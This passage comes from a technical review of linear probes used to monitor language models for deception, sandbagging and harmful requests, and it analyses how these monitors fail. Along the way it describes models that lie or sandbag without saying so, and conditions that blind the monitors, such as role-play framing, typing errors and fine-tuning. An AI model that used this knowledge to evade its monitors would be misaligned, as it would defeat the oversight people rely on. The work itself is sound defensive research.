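Transfer can fail more badly than it did for Yoo and Skapars. On five open Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, probes trained on Roleplaying had AUROCs of 0.157 to 0.273 on sandbagging. In every model, they usually ranked deceptive answers below honest ones, by far more than sampling error could explain. Flipping the sign of the probes' scores would have raised AUROC to roughly 0.73 to 0.84, but choosing the sign requires labelled sandbagging examples. AUROC averaged 0.468 over all 30 transfers between Roleplaying, insider trading and sandbagging, compared with 0.88 to 0.91 on held-out examples from the training dataset.

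These figures come from a small test and do not contradict the much better results on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The 70B model wrote the replies, and the five smaller models only processed the text. The datasets also differ in format, with free-form dialogue in Roleplaying and multiple-choice answers in the sandbagging set. Probes trained on the sandbagging set scored 0.99 or higher on held-out examples even in the 1B model, which suggests a shortcut. The source of the question could provide one, because the deceptive answers come mostly from a set of questions about hazardous knowledge and the honest ones mostly from a general exam. A rule based only on the question's source has an AUROC of 0.946.

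The reversal also depends on how the score is computed. In the 3B Llama model, averaging activations over the whole reply gave 0.221, while using only the last four tokens for both training and testing gave 0.577. The lowest figure, 0.157, came from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Yoo and Skapars measured 0.606 in the same model for the same pair of tasks, using a later layer and a different set of labelled replies. A reversed ranking in one pipeline is therefore poor evidence that the model represents sandbagging as the opposite of a roleplayed lie. It is equally consistent with an incidental feature switching sides, as in the (2, −2) case above.

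### Wording, format and other shortcuts

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) give direct evidence that probes for harmful requests can learn wording. They trained classifiers on the final-layer activation at a prompt's last token to separate malicious requests from ordinary ones. The classifiers were more than 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same datasets. They were then tested on prompts from other collections. One classifier, built on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, recognised only 0.5% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, a standard safety benchmark, but wrongly flagged 5.4% of the harmless ones in Dolly, a public set of instructions.

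Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite harmful requests to remove the harm while keeping most of the wording, for example by replacing "bomb" with "bread" in a request for instructions. The classifiers still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless rewrites. When GPT-4o then paraphrased the harmless requests, the classifiers classified 83% to 100% of them as harmless. The phrasing of a request thus influenced the verdict more than its content did. A classifier that only counts words and short phrases was nearly as accurate on the original data, usually above 95%, so the original test was unlikely to reveal the problem.

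*The Illusion of Intent* (2026) reports an even larger effect, with AUROC falling from 1.0 to below 0.10 after the removal of words that predicted the label. The paper presents this as evidence that probes count keywords. But a probe that relied only on those words should have fallen to 0.5. A value below 0.10 means that the probe must also have been responding to something else in the prompts that was negatively correlated with the label.

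Other probes have detected more than keywords. Tsatsos trained probes and text-only classifiers on the same XSTest prompts, in which harmful and harmless requests contain the same alarming words. The probes beat the best text-only classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 AUROC. On prompts from other collections, their advantage ranged from 0.03 to 0.20 depending on the model, so for some models the text-only classifier did nearly as well.

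Probes for deception and similar behaviours can take a further shortcut, because the transcript often states what the model is doing. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* (ICML 2026) examines this problem for sandbagging, sycophancy and bias. In the usual evaluations, the system prompt may tell the model to behave this way, or the model's written reasoning may mention that it is doing so. Developers routinely filter out such passages when they test text-only monitors, because the test would otherwise be too easy. Doing the same for probes lowered AUROC by 8 to 38 points out of 100, depending on the setting.

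The study also included model organisms trained to show the behaviour without putting it into words. On the bias organism, probes had an AUROC of 0.58, compared with 0.74 in the unfiltered evaluation. On the sandbagging organism, they had an AUROC of 0.51, compared with 0.89. These results are harder to interpret than those of the filtering experiment, because the model has changed as well as the text. An AUROC of 0.51 could mean that the probe needed the missing words, that the extra training rotated the direction representing sandbagging, or that the organism has no linear trace of sandbagging.

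A change of format alone can make a probe fail. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) re-examines probes meant to detect whether a model recognises that it is being tested. Benchmarks tend to have a distinctive layout, and when layout and genre were partly controlled, the probes responded overwhelmingly to layout. They did not generalise across free-form prompts.

### The situation and the action

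To raise an alert before the model acts, a monitor needs information about what the model will do, which is easy to confuse with information about the situation it is in. In *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action*, Fomin, David and LeVi (2026) measured both in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They wrote the opening of an unsafe reply for the model and probed the last token of that opening, before the model continued.

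Probes identified the domain of the prompt almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.999. The best probe for what the model would do next reached 0.801, and its accuracy was only 5.1 percentage points higher than always guessing the more common outcome. Probes trained in one domain and used in another gave no improvement in five of the six pairings. Kumar and colleagues' result gives reason to expect this. If the model continues unsafely more often in some domains than in others, the domain is a strong, easily read feature that predicts the label, so training will give it weight. But within a new domain, that feature doesn't help distinguish one action from another.

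Fomin and colleagues found the same confusion in a different kind of monitor. They took a direction that separated a fine-tuned Qwen coding model from its base version with an AUROC of 1.000 and used it to look for misbehaviour. The score did not cross the threshold in any of 342 cases in which a Qwen model went on with an unsafe reply, so the direction's ability to separate the two models did not make it useful for predicting these replies.

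### Rotation, or a probe that never read the behaviour

Many researchers have compared probe directions from different domains and usually found them far apart. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) compares directions for correct answers on science questions, biology exam questions and common misconceptions. In five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, no cosine between these directions exceeded 0.31 and most were below 0.17. We would expect such low cosines if the model represented correctness separately for each task, but also if each probe direction mostly reflected the quirks of its own dataset, as in the example with denials.

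A reweighted angle predicts transfer much better but has the same limitation. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, compared probes A and B using

w_A·Σw_B / √((w_A·Σw_A)(w_B·Σw_B)),

where Σ is the covariance of the test activations. This explained 98% of the variance in transfer AUROC, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. The formula is the correlation between the scores that the two probes give to the test examples. Since B was trained on the test domain and separates it well, A must do well to the extent that it agrees with B. The measure can say how badly a probe will transfer, provided someone already has labelled data from the new domain, but it is silent on why.

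Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, tested the two readings on hallucination, in which a model states something false or unsupported. The directions from three datasets had an average cosine of 0.116. To check whether formatting was responsible, they split one of the datasets, TruthfulQA, by question category, and the directions from the two halves had a cosine of 0.849. They conclude that different kinds of hallucination occupy different directions and that formatting plays a minor part.

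The test doesn't establish that conclusion, because the two halves of TruthfulQA share a format as well as a kind of hallucination. Either could explain a high cosine within the dataset and a low one between datasets. A smaller experiment in the same paper is more informative. Lee and colleagues kept to TruthfulQA but had the model write its own answers instead of processing prepared ones. With only that change, the cosine between the two directions was −0.095, and the transferred direction scored an AUROC of 0.477, no better than chance.

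A better test starts within the training domain and separates the behaviour from the words and format that usually accompany it. If the probe still ranks the bad cases higher when both classes have the same words and format, it detects something closer to the behaviour. If its score follows the format regardless of the behaviour, it never detected the behaviour, and there is no rotation to explain. The rewriting experiment by Wang and colleagues is a test of this kind, and their probes failed it. Tsatsos's probes partly passed, since they beat the text-only classifier despite shared vocabulary.

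Successful transfer also needs checking. In *Rift* (2026), probes trained on lies about one subject detected lies about two others with an AUROC of 1.000 for every combination of training and test subjects. All the lies followed one template, so the probes may have been detecting the template rather than the lying.

Refitting the probe in the new domain is also necessary, but a refitted probe that performs well does not prove that the behaviour's representation has rotated, because the probe may rely on a new shortcut. For example, a probe fitted to the sandbagging set could succeed by detecting each question's source. Showing rotation requires probes that pass the matched test in both domains and still point in different directions.

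The evidence from training a probe on several domains at once is easy to overrate. Ying and colleagues trained probes on five types of true and false statement in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The probes transferred well between these types but had AUROCs of around 0.55 on sycophantic lies and on a set in which the user expects false claims, so that a true statement counts as the lie. A probe trained on all the domains together did well on each, and Ying and colleagues conclude that general truth directions exist even where transfer between pairs of domains fails.

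However, such a direction may not reflect anything the domains share. Suppose eight domains have unrelated behaviour directions, each of which separates the two classes by 6 standard deviations. A probe whose direction is the sum of all eight still separates them by 6/√8, or about 2.1, standard deviations in every domain, which gives an AUROC of 0.93. Ying and colleagues suggest that their general directions may be sums of this kind. A stricter test, and the relevant one for an operator facing an unfamiliar domain, leaves the target domain out of the training mixture. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) does this with seven tasks and reports substantial drops on all of them. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) is more encouraging about changes of style alone. Deception probes for Gemma 3 models collapsed when the style changed, but training on varied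 styles restored an AUROC of about 0.98 on styles they had not seen. Since the models still held a usable signal, much of the failure must have come from the narrow training data.

Researchers can also intervene by adding a multiple of the direction to the activations and observing whether the behaviour changes. Lee and colleagues found that strengthening their hallucination direction made Qwen2.5-7B less truthful and that removing it helped, which would be unlikely if the direction tracked only formatting. But a direction that is good for detecting a behaviour may not be good for changing it. In an 8B Llama model, Ying and colleagues found that most domain-specific directions slightly improved the model's preference for correct answers, while the general direction, which was better for detection across domains, made it worse. Fomin and colleagues found that the effect of steering with emotion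 directions in a blackmail scenario looked less specific once they compared it with the effect of directions for cats, weather and sports. An intervention therefore counts as evidence only if unrelated directions of the same size do not have the same effect.

The experiments suggest that different probes fail for different reasons. The harmful-request probes in Wang and colleagues' study had mostly learned phrasing, so "rotation" does not describe their failure. The Roleplaying probe seems to have mixed surface cues with a more general contrast, since components chosen without target labels recovered most of the lost performance on one insider-trading test. On Sandbagging they recovered only a quarter, and it is still unclear whether the rest was lost because a deception direction moved or because the probe had never learned that direction.

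## Movement within one input: token position, typing errors, conversation and layer

A change of domain alters the task, wording and format at once, so it is hard to tell which made a probe fail. Researchers can isolate the cause better if they keep the model and the request the same and change something smaller, such as the text around the request, a few keystrokes or the earlier conversation. Activations also differ across token positions and layers within a single input, so a probe fitted at one position or layer may not work at another.

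### Harmful requests inside misleading framing

Many safety probes read only the activation at the last token of the prompt, just before the model begins its reply. Doda tested probes of this type, following a design from *Internal Activation as the Polar Star for Steering Unsafe LLM Behavior* (Han, Qian and colleagues, 2025), which used it to decide when a model should refuse. The probe multiplies the activation by a matrix to get 64 numbers, sets the negative ones to zero and computes a score from the rest, so the score depends only on the activation's components along 64 directions. Setting the negative numbers to zero makes the probe slightly nonlinear, but Han and colleagues found that a purely linear version performed almost as well.

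Doda trained the probes on plainly worded harmful requests and harmless ones. GPT-4 wrote many of the harmless ones by replacing the harmful words in a request and keeping its sentence structure, which makes it harder for a probe to succeed by detecting style. Doda then tested the probes on held-out harmful requests, both as written and inside misleading framing such as role play. The false alarms in the last row come from the harmless prompts in XSTest.

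| Share of prompts flagged | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 95.0% | 94.6% | 95.0% |
| Framed harmful requests | 72.2% | 86.9% | 63.6% |
| Harmless XSTest prompts | 23.0% | 32.5% | 36.0% |

The drop is not due to the requests being unfamiliar, because the same probes detected at least 96% of plain harmful requests from two other collections. Lowering the threshold would not be a good fix either, since the probes already flag a quarter to a third of the harmless XSTest prompts.

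Doda also tested whether the probes were too narrow by increasing the number of directions they read from 64 to 1,024. Detection of framed requests rose from 72.2% to 78.0% in Llama and from 86.9% to 87.6% in Mistral, but fell from 63.6% to 55.7% in OLMo3. In Mistral, the rate varied between 83.1% and 91.9% at intermediate widths. Because the detection threshold was fixed at 0.5, some of the variation may come from shifts in the scores. But if width had been the main problem, reading 16 times as many directions should have improved detection much more. Extra directions help only if the training data lead the probe to put useful weight on them, and plain requests contain no examples of framing.

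### Low probe-visible energy and its chance level

To locate the missed signal, Doda computed the direction from the mean activation of harmless training prompts to the mean activation of the framed requests that the probe missed. The probe-visible energy of this direction, the share of its squared length that lies in the 64-dimensional subspace, was 3.5% in Llama, 2.4% in Mistral and 3.2% in OLMo3. Doda concludes that the missed requests differ from harmless prompts mainly along directions that the probe reads poorly.

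The visible energy of random directions averages 1.6%, with a standard deviation of 0.27 percentage points, so the measured values are 3 to 7 standard deviations above chance. The chance level is the same for all three models because activations in Mistral and OLMo3 have as many coordinates as those in Llama, according to *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025) and *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026). The direction of the missed requests has 96–98% of its squared length outside the subspace, but a random direction would typically have somewhat more, so this is not evidence that anything moved it there.

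The direction from harmless to harmful training prompts is a more useful comparison, because the probes were trained to detect it. Its probe-visible energy was 9.0%, 12.3% and 12.6%, so about nine tenths of its squared length lies outside the subspace, yet the probes still detect 95% of plain requests. The direction of the missed requests has only a fifth to two fifths as much visible energy. This fits Doda's reading, but the way Doda chose and compared the prompts would also lower the figure.

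The probe selected the prompts in the average. A request counts as missed when the probe classifies it as harmless from its 64 numbers, so missed requests will tend to resemble harmless prompts within the subspace, wherever the rest of their activations lie. Selection also affects another of Doda's results. Within the subspace, the difference between detected and missed requests had a cosine of 0.68–0.78 with the training direction. Doda takes this to mean that the probe detects framed requests that still resemble plain harmful ones. But we would expect a high cosine whenever a probe trained on that contrast determines which requests count as detected or missed.

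The comparison also mixes harm with framing, because it compares framed harmful requests with plain harmless ones. Suppose the training direction has a squared length of 100, of which 9 is visible. If the framing adds a component of squared length 157, at right angles to the training direction and entirely outside the subspace, the visible share of the energy drops from 9% to 9/257, or 3.5%. This matches the figure for Llama, even though no score has changed.

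In the notation used earlier, the difference between all framed harmful requests and plain harmless ones is 2(a + t), where a is the shared part of the behaviour's trace and t is the translation due to framing. The interaction r, which causes rotation, cancels out. Measuring rotation would require comparing harmful and harmless requests within the same framing. Doda's test has no harmless framed requests, so it shows that the probes miss many framed requests, but not whether the cause is translation, rotation or signal loss.

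### What the earlier tokens reveal

Doda also ran the same frozen probes on every token of the prompt instead of only the last. This required finding the original request inside the framed prompt, which was possible for 87 of the 250 missed requests in Llama, 65 of 118 in Mistral and 127 of 328 in OLMo3. In all of these cases, the score crossed the threshold somewhere within the request. The highest score there averaged between 0.95 and 1.00, compared with 0.12 to 0.17 at the last token. On plain harmful requests, scores were high in both places. Doda concludes that the probe can detect the request where it appears, but that the signal has faded by the end of the prompt.

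Using the highest score over all tokens detected every framed request, but it also flagged every harmless XSTest prompt. In Llama, the highest score averaged 0.998 in both the XSTest prompts and the missed harmful requests, so a stricter threshold would hardly help.

The probes were trained only on last tokens, so nothing in training kept their scores low on harmless tokens elsewhere. When the monitor takes the maximum score, one high-scoring token is enough to flag the whole prompt. If each token had an independent 5% chance of crossing the threshold, a harmless prompt of 15 tokens would be flagged 54% of the time. A rate of 100% on short prompts suggests that the false-alarm rate at earlier positions is far above 5% per token, or that the probe gives a high score to some formatting token that every prompt contains.

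This result also weakens the conclusion about earlier tokens. If some token in every harmless prompt gets a high score, a high score within a harmful request is poor evidence that the probe detected the harm. Doda would need to compare the highest scores within harmful and harmless requests of similar length.

Averaging over tokens has the opposite weakness, because a short harmful passage barely changes the average of a long prompt. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts failed on long ones, and they designed probes that pick out high-scoring tokens or passages partly to avoid this dilution.

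Doda's alternative uses the whole sequence of activations. It first reduces each activation in the user's text to its 64 leading principal components, then fits two hidden Markov models, one to plain harmful prompts and one to plain harmless ones. Such a model treats a sequence as switching between a few unobserved states (two in this case), each of which produces activations scattered around its own mean. The score for a prompt of T tokens with compressed activations z is

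s(z) = (1/T)·[log p_harm(z) − log p_harmless(z)],

where each p is the probability density that one of the models gives to the sequence. Doda set the threshold on the plain training prompts alone.

This trajectory model detected 97–98% of the framed requests. It recovered 94.4% of those the last-token probe had missed in Llama, 89.8% in Mistral and 94.5% in OLMo3. False alarms on XSTest fell to 9.5%, 15.0% and 6.0%. Doda presents the model as a diagnostic tool, not a finished monitor.

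These results are encouraging because the model beats the last-token probe on both measures without training on any framed prompts. But without harmless framed prompts, we don't know whether it responds to the harm or to the framing. Framed prompts are unlike anything in either training set, and the harmful model might fit them slightly better for a superficial reason. For example, some harmless training prompts are reading-comprehension questions, whereas harmful requests tend to be instructions. Score and prompt length were also correlated within some test sets, by up to 0.48.

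### Typing errors near the end of a message

Even a few wrong keystrokes can change the activation that a probe reads. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) replaced letters with their neighbours on the keyboard in 100 ordinary prompts and recorded activations with and without each error in three models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. At the mistyped token, the two activations were about equally long but 43° to 56° apart on average, depending on the model and layer.

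This angle is between two activations, not between two behaviour directions, so it does not show that the behaviour direction has rotated. Some change at that token is inevitable, because the model is processing a different token. For a last-token probe, the change that remains at the end of the message matters more. David and colleagues found that the change dropped below 15% of its original size within about ten tokens. The table gives the angle at the last token for several kinds of error in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For comparison, the angle between two different prompts averages 34.6°.

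| Error | Distance from last token | Angle at last token |
|---|---|---|
| Missing space | 10 tokens | 3.4° |
| Neighbouring key | 10 tokens | 4.7° |
| Full stop instead of question mark | 1 token | 7.9° |
| Slash instead of question mark | 1 token | 26.4° |

An activation of length R that turns by an angle θ moves a distance of 2R·sin(θ/2). This distance is 0.08R for a typical wrong letter ten tokens back and 0.46R for the slash. The probe's score can change by at most this distance times the length of w, reaching that maximum only if the activation moves parallel to w.

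The effect of a typing error has little room to fade in a short message. When David and colleagues changed "France" to "Crance" in a one-line question about the country's capital, the activation at the last token rotated by 44.2°, but the model still answered that the capital is Paris.

David and colleagues trained a linear probe to separate malicious prompts from benign ones, using 168,440 prompts from 29 public datasets. They made an average of 3.3 character edits per test prompt, mostly near the end. AUROC fell only slightly, from 0.998 to 0.9925, but recall at a 1% false-positive rate fell from 97.4% to 85.4%.

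A uniform shift cannot account for the loss, because David and colleagues reset the threshold on the mistyped prompts. The median change in score for malicious prompts was zero, but the scores of one in twenty fell by at least 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1. Scores for some benign prompts rose. The errors therefore appear to have mainly increased the scatter within each class, which lowers recall at a strict threshold well before it has much effect on AUROC.

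A small neural network applied to the same token lost 12.5 percentage points of recall, about the same as the linear probe, so a more flexible classifier did not help. Probes that used more tokens lost much less. A linear probe on the average of the last 16 activations lost 0.9 points, and three nonlinear probes that used the whole message lost 0.5 points or less.

Because the effect fades, a probe that reads one token may also still work if it reads a later one. David and colleagues appended about 30 tokens of neutral text after the user's message, retrained the probe on the activation at the end of that text and discarded the text before the model replied. Typing errors then lowered recall by only 0.6 points, compared with 3.7 points when they retrained the original probe on mistyped prompts.

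These remedies depend on the errors being few and local. When David and colleagues mistyped every second word, the probe that averaged a nonlinear transformation over the whole message lost 16.8 points, compared with 6.9 for the last-token probe. Probes that could weight tokens differently lost about 4. Errors this dense also change the model's responses. A language-model judge rated responses to messages with a few errors as equivalent to the original responses in 82–96% of cases, depending on the model and type of prompt, but in 50–76% when every second word was mistyped. Some responses switched between refusal and compliance, in both directions.

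Typing errors are a small problem compared with unfamiliar data. When David and colleagues tested on a dataset left out of training, recall averaged 38.9% across the seven datasets that contained both classes. Typing errors reduced it by a further 3.5 points. A monitor that catches 97% of malicious prompts in ordinary cross-validation may therefore miss many more on unfamiliar data than its sensitivity to typing errors suggests.

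### Topics that reverse during a conversation

As well as adding scatter, a longer context can make a probe for factual answers rank false answers above true ones on the topic under discussion. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) reported this in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. Their main model was Google's Gemma 3 27B.

The researchers started with yes/no questions, half of which had "yes" as the correct answer. They presented each question to the model twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and recorded the activation at the answer token. Logistic regression on these activations found a direction that separates correct from incorrect answers. Because they supplied both answers, they could measure how the model represents an answer it would not have given.

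In the first test, Lampinen and colleagues gave the model a short exchange that declared an "opposite day" and included two examples of reversed answers. By the end of the exchange, the probe ranked incorrect answers above correct ones, even for science questions unrelated to the examples. A probe for ethical answers reversed in the same way. Lampinen and colleagues suspected that the first probe had learned to detect the answer the model was supposed to give, which in ordinary contexts is also the true answer. They therefore added opposite-day examples, labelled by factual correctness, to the probe's training data so that it had to work whether or not the context called for reversed answers.

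They then replayed two longer conversations. In one, adapted from a published exchange, the model discusses its own consciousness. In the other, it makes claims about the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. At various points they inserted test questions and computed the margin

Σ [φ(q, correct) − φ(q, incorrect)],

where φ is the probe's score for an answer to question q and the sum runs over the questions. The margin is positive if correct answers score higher overall.

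The margin for general questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, stayed positive throughout both conversations. For questions about the topic of the conversation, such as whether the model has subjective experiences, it turned negative. The model's own answers followed the same pattern. Its accuracy on general questions fell only from 99% to 95% after either conversation. On questions about consciousness it fell from 86.4% to 36.4%, and on questions about chakras from 77.8% to zero. (The labels for the first set assume that the model has no subjective experiences, which is more open to dispute than the facts about chakras.)

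Shifting the activations for both answers to a question by the same vector leaves the margin unchanged, so a negative margin means that, on this topic, the direction from incorrect to correct answers is more than 90° away from the probe direction. The same probe still works for general questions at the same point in the conversation, so the reversal does not apply to all activations. An operator who checked the probe mid-conversation with well-known facts would therefore miss this failure.

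Lampinen and colleagues did not test whether a refitted linear probe could still separate true from false answers on the reversed topics, so their results do not rule out signal loss. The signal did survive in a similar case in *The Truth Was Never Gone*. A probe trained on ally trials ranked the answers to rivals in reverse, but a probe trained on both ally and rival trials ranked them correctly.

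Replaying text that another model had written had much the same effect as an actual conversation with Gemma. In a scripted argument in which two copies of a model disagree about whether they are conscious, the margin swung back and forth with the side the model was on. In the chakra conversation, the margin partly recovered after one more exchange, in which the model criticised its earlier statements. Science-fiction stories that the model had supposedly written on request changed the margin much less.

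Lampinen and colleagues think the representations change to fit the role the conversation gives the model, not because its underlying knowledge has changed. The quick reversals in the argument support this, as does the weak effect of stories, which present similar content as explicit fiction. The study covers only a few conversations, chosen for their dramatic content, so it is unclear how common such reversals are in everyday use. The effect was somewhat weaker in the 12B version of Gemma 3 and nearly absent in the 4B version, so it may depend on how well a model uses its context. Qwen3 14B also showed the opposite-day reversal, but its answers to the consciousness questions were too unreliable for the longer tests.

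### Directions that change with depth

A behaviour direction also changes between layers, since each layer adds an update to the residual stream. Henry (2026), in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, measured this for 17 concepts in 29 models. Henry divided each model's layers into regions, each around a depth where the concept's two classes are especially well separated, and compared the difference-of-means direction at the start and end of a region. The average cosine was 0.285, an angle of 73°. Estimation error explains little of this, because repeated estimates had a cosine of about 0.97. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) reports a similar pattern in four models. Most directions had a cosine of about 0.5 with their counterparts two layers away and were nearly unrelated to those eight layers away.

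A behaviour's direction can change from layer to layer, so a probe direction from one layer generally cannot be reused at another. This does not affect a probe that always reads the layer it was trained on. The greater risk for a frozen probe is that a new condition changes the behaviour's direction at that same layer, and the size of this change can depend heavily on the layer's depth.

Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Representations in Motion*, measured this kind of change for true and false statements. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whether each statement was true and instructed it either to be honest or to lie. At every layer, they computed the direction from false to true statements under each instruction. The two directions were nearly parallel in the early layers where they first appeared. They began to diverge at around layer 9 of 32, became perpendicular, and were nearly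 opposite in the later layers. The researchers interpret this as the model first retrieving the fact and then transforming its representation to follow the instruction.

A simple mixture of two signals would produce the same pattern without the truth signal moving. Suppose the activations contain one component for whether the statement is true and another for the answer the model is about to give. The two always agree when the model is honest and always disagree when it lies. The answer component is then the interaction r in the formula from Yang, Saxe and Latham, and the truth component is the shared part a. In early layers there is no answer component yet, so the cosine between the honest and lying conditions is 1. The cosine is 0 once the answer component is as long as the truth component, and (1 − 9)/(1 + 9), or −0.8, when the answer component is three times as long.

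High accuracy in the late layers does not settle which account is right. Yang, Chan and colleagues could still separate true from false statements there in both conditions, but their main analysis excluded the trials in which the model failed to lie. In the remaining trials, the answer is enough to tell whether the statement is true, so a classifier could succeed from the answer alone. *The Truth Was Never Gone* provides somewhat better evidence that a representation of truth can survive separately. A probe trained with truth labels for both allies and rivals cannot fit those labels with a linear combination of the role and the answer, yet these probes ranked the answers to rivals perfectly at late layers in most tests. The paper has no results for new ally trials, so it does not establish that one probe works for both roles. The probe fitted only on allies also worked for rivals at some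 earlier layers and reversed only in later ones.

The statistical support for the rotation varies between tasks. Yang, Chan and colleagues measured the largest drop in cosine from any layer in the first half of the model to any layer in the second half, which can range from 0 to 2. They compared it with the drops they got after shuffling the true/false labels. For lying, the average drop was 1.45, far more than the shuffled labels produced (p < 0.0001). Spatial questions that required taking another person's point of view gave a similar result. For sycophancy, the drop was 1.16, but shuffled labels gave a drop at least that large 63% of the time, so this test does not support the paper's claim that sycophancy shows the same rotation. Hallucination, which was meant to show no rotation, had a smaller but statistically significant drop of 0.88. Picking the largest drop among many pairs of layers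 tends to give high values, even for directions that are mostly noise.

Further experiments link the rotation of the factuality direction to the lie. A few attention heads (the components that move information between tokens) in the middle layers strongly affected the answer. When Yang, Chan and colleagues replaced these heads' outputs during an honest run with their average outputs from lying runs, both the answer and the factuality direction shifted towards those of a lie. Doing the same with randomly chosen heads had almost no effect. They conclude that the lie and the rotation share a cause, but they do not conclude that the rotation produces the lie.

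A developer who trains truth probes only on honest answers could get excellent accuracy at both an early-middle layer and a late one. If the model later lies, the early-middle probe may still rank true statements above false ones, while the late probe ranks false statements higher. The developer could not detect this difference by comparing the probes' accuracy on held-out honest examples.

A monitor can also read several layers at once. Yang, Chan and colleagues projected the activations at every layer onto three directions and trained a classifier on the resulting paths to distinguish honest answers, successful lies and failed attempts to lie. It was 90% accurate on new statements, compared with 33% for guessing, and 77% accurate with instructions it had not been trained on. In scenarios where the model had an incentive to deceive but no instruction to do so, such as a salesperson trying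 to close a sale, its accuracy was 68%, while a classifier trained on those scenarios reached 82%. The patterns learned from instructed lies therefore apply partly to uninstructed ones, but this classifier also loses accuracy outside its training conditions.

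## Changes to the model: fine-tuning, quantization and training against the probe

Developers often keep the same probe after they compress a model to make it cheaper to run, fine-tune it on new data or continue its reinforcement learning. The changed model produces different activations for the same prompt, so probe weights fitted to the old activations may not suit the new ones.

### How an update reaches the probe's score

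If an update changes the activation for an input from x to x + Δ(x), the frozen probe's score for that input changes by w·Δ(x), where w is the probe's weight vector. If this change is the same for every input, all the scores shift equally. If it is lower on average for inputs with the behaviour than for inputs without it, the gap between the two classes' mean scores shrinks. Any variation in the change that is unrelated to the behaviour adds scatter to the scores.

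These effects combine. For example, a probe's mean positive and negative scores might start 3 standard deviations apart. If an update lowers the positive scores by 1 standard deviation on average and adds independent noise of 1 standard deviation to every score, the separation falls to 2/√2, or about 1.4, of the new standard deviations. AUROC drops from 0.98 to 0.84, and recall at a 1% false-positive rate drops from 75% to 18%, even if the operator resets the threshold.

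Fine-tuning probably changes a model's representations in large part by putting existing directions to new uses. Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Feature Drift* using sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite each activation as a weighted sum of a few directions, called features, from a long learned list. A list learned on a base model reconstructed the activations of its chat version about as well as the base model's own, but individual features now responded to different inputs. Some of the base model's features now activated on harmful instructions in the chat model, and interventions confirmed that they helped produce refusals. Fitting a probe on the base model would not have led it to give weight to these features, because they took on this role only later.

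### Twelve updates to two models

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) is the broadest test of frozen probes under routine updates. Duan trained probes on two openly available chat models, Google's Gemma-2-2B-it and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and applied them unchanged to updated versions of the same models.

Five of the twelve updates were forms of quantization, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits. INT8 rounds each weight to one of 256 levels and NF4 to one of 16. GPTQ and AWQ also compress only the weights, but they use sample data to limit how much the rounding changes each layer's output. W8A8 stores both the weights and the activations in 8 bits.

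The other seven updates fine-tuned the model with LoRA (low-rank adaptation) or a variant of it. LoRA leaves the original weight matrices unchanged and trains a small correction to each, which is the product of two thin matrices. Duan trained one adapter on general instructions, one on safety and refusals, and one on rewriting text to remove personal information. For three more updates, Duan merged each of these adapters into the model by permanently adding its corrections to the original weights. The last update used QLoRA, which trains an adapter on top of a model already quantized to 4 bits, and Duan trained this one only on safety data.

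The four monitors were logistic-regression probes on the last token of the prompt. One detected harmful requests, one detected personal information such as names and addresses, and one separated high-stakes situations from low-stakes ones in synthetic examples. The fourth, which Duan calls refusal-compliance, separated the harmful prompts in XSTest from the similarly worded harmless ones. Duan trained each probe at six layers, five times per layer on different random subsets of the training data.

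The design has 2,880 cells, one for each combination of model, monitor, update, layer and training run. There were no public GPTQ, AWQ or W8A8 versions of the Gemma model, which left 2,520 cells. Duan fixed the criteria before the full run. A cell counted only if the probe had an AUROC of at least 0.75 before the update, and all 2,520 did. A big drop is a fall in AUROC of 0.05 or more. An operational failure is an AUROC below 0.70 after the update, whatever it was before.

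| Update | Cells | Median change in AUROC | Big drops | Operational failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INT8, NF4 | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| GPTQ, AWQ | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| W8A8 | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.75% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.75% |

The contrast between quantization and fine-tuning held for cut-offs from 0.03 to 0.07, with the share of big drops staying below 7% after quantization and above 35% after every kind of fine-tuning. Duan's explanation is that engineers design quantization, but not fine-tuning, to preserve what a model computes. Merging an adapter made almost no difference to which cells failed, so the damage comes from the change in the weights, not from how the adapter is served.

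The ranking of QLoRA as the worst update is less secure. Its 240 cells come from only two adapters, one per model, both trained on safety data, while the LoRA figure averages over three kinds of training data. A fair comparison would use only the LoRA results for safety data. The study's 2,520 cells also amount to only 504 distinct combinations, because the five training runs in each combination share the same updated model and most of their examples. The paper's confidence intervals treat the cells as independent, so they are too narrow, but the gap between 2% and 43% is too large for this to matter.

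AUROC doesn't change when every probe score shifts by the same amount. The absence of operational failures after quantization therefore shows only that quantization preserved the ranking of the scores, and the old thresholds may still be wrong.

### Why some monitors failed more than others

The failure rate also depended heavily on what the probe was meant to detect.

| Monitor | Median AUROC before update | Median change in AUROC | Median change in recall at 1% false positives | Big drops | Operational failures |
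|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.848 | −0.089 | −6.7 points | 57.1% | 28.4% |
| Harmful requests | 0.946 | −0.024 | −10.0 points | 35.9% | 4.3% |
| High stakes | 0.983 | −0.014 | −11.7 points | 21.0% | 4.0% |
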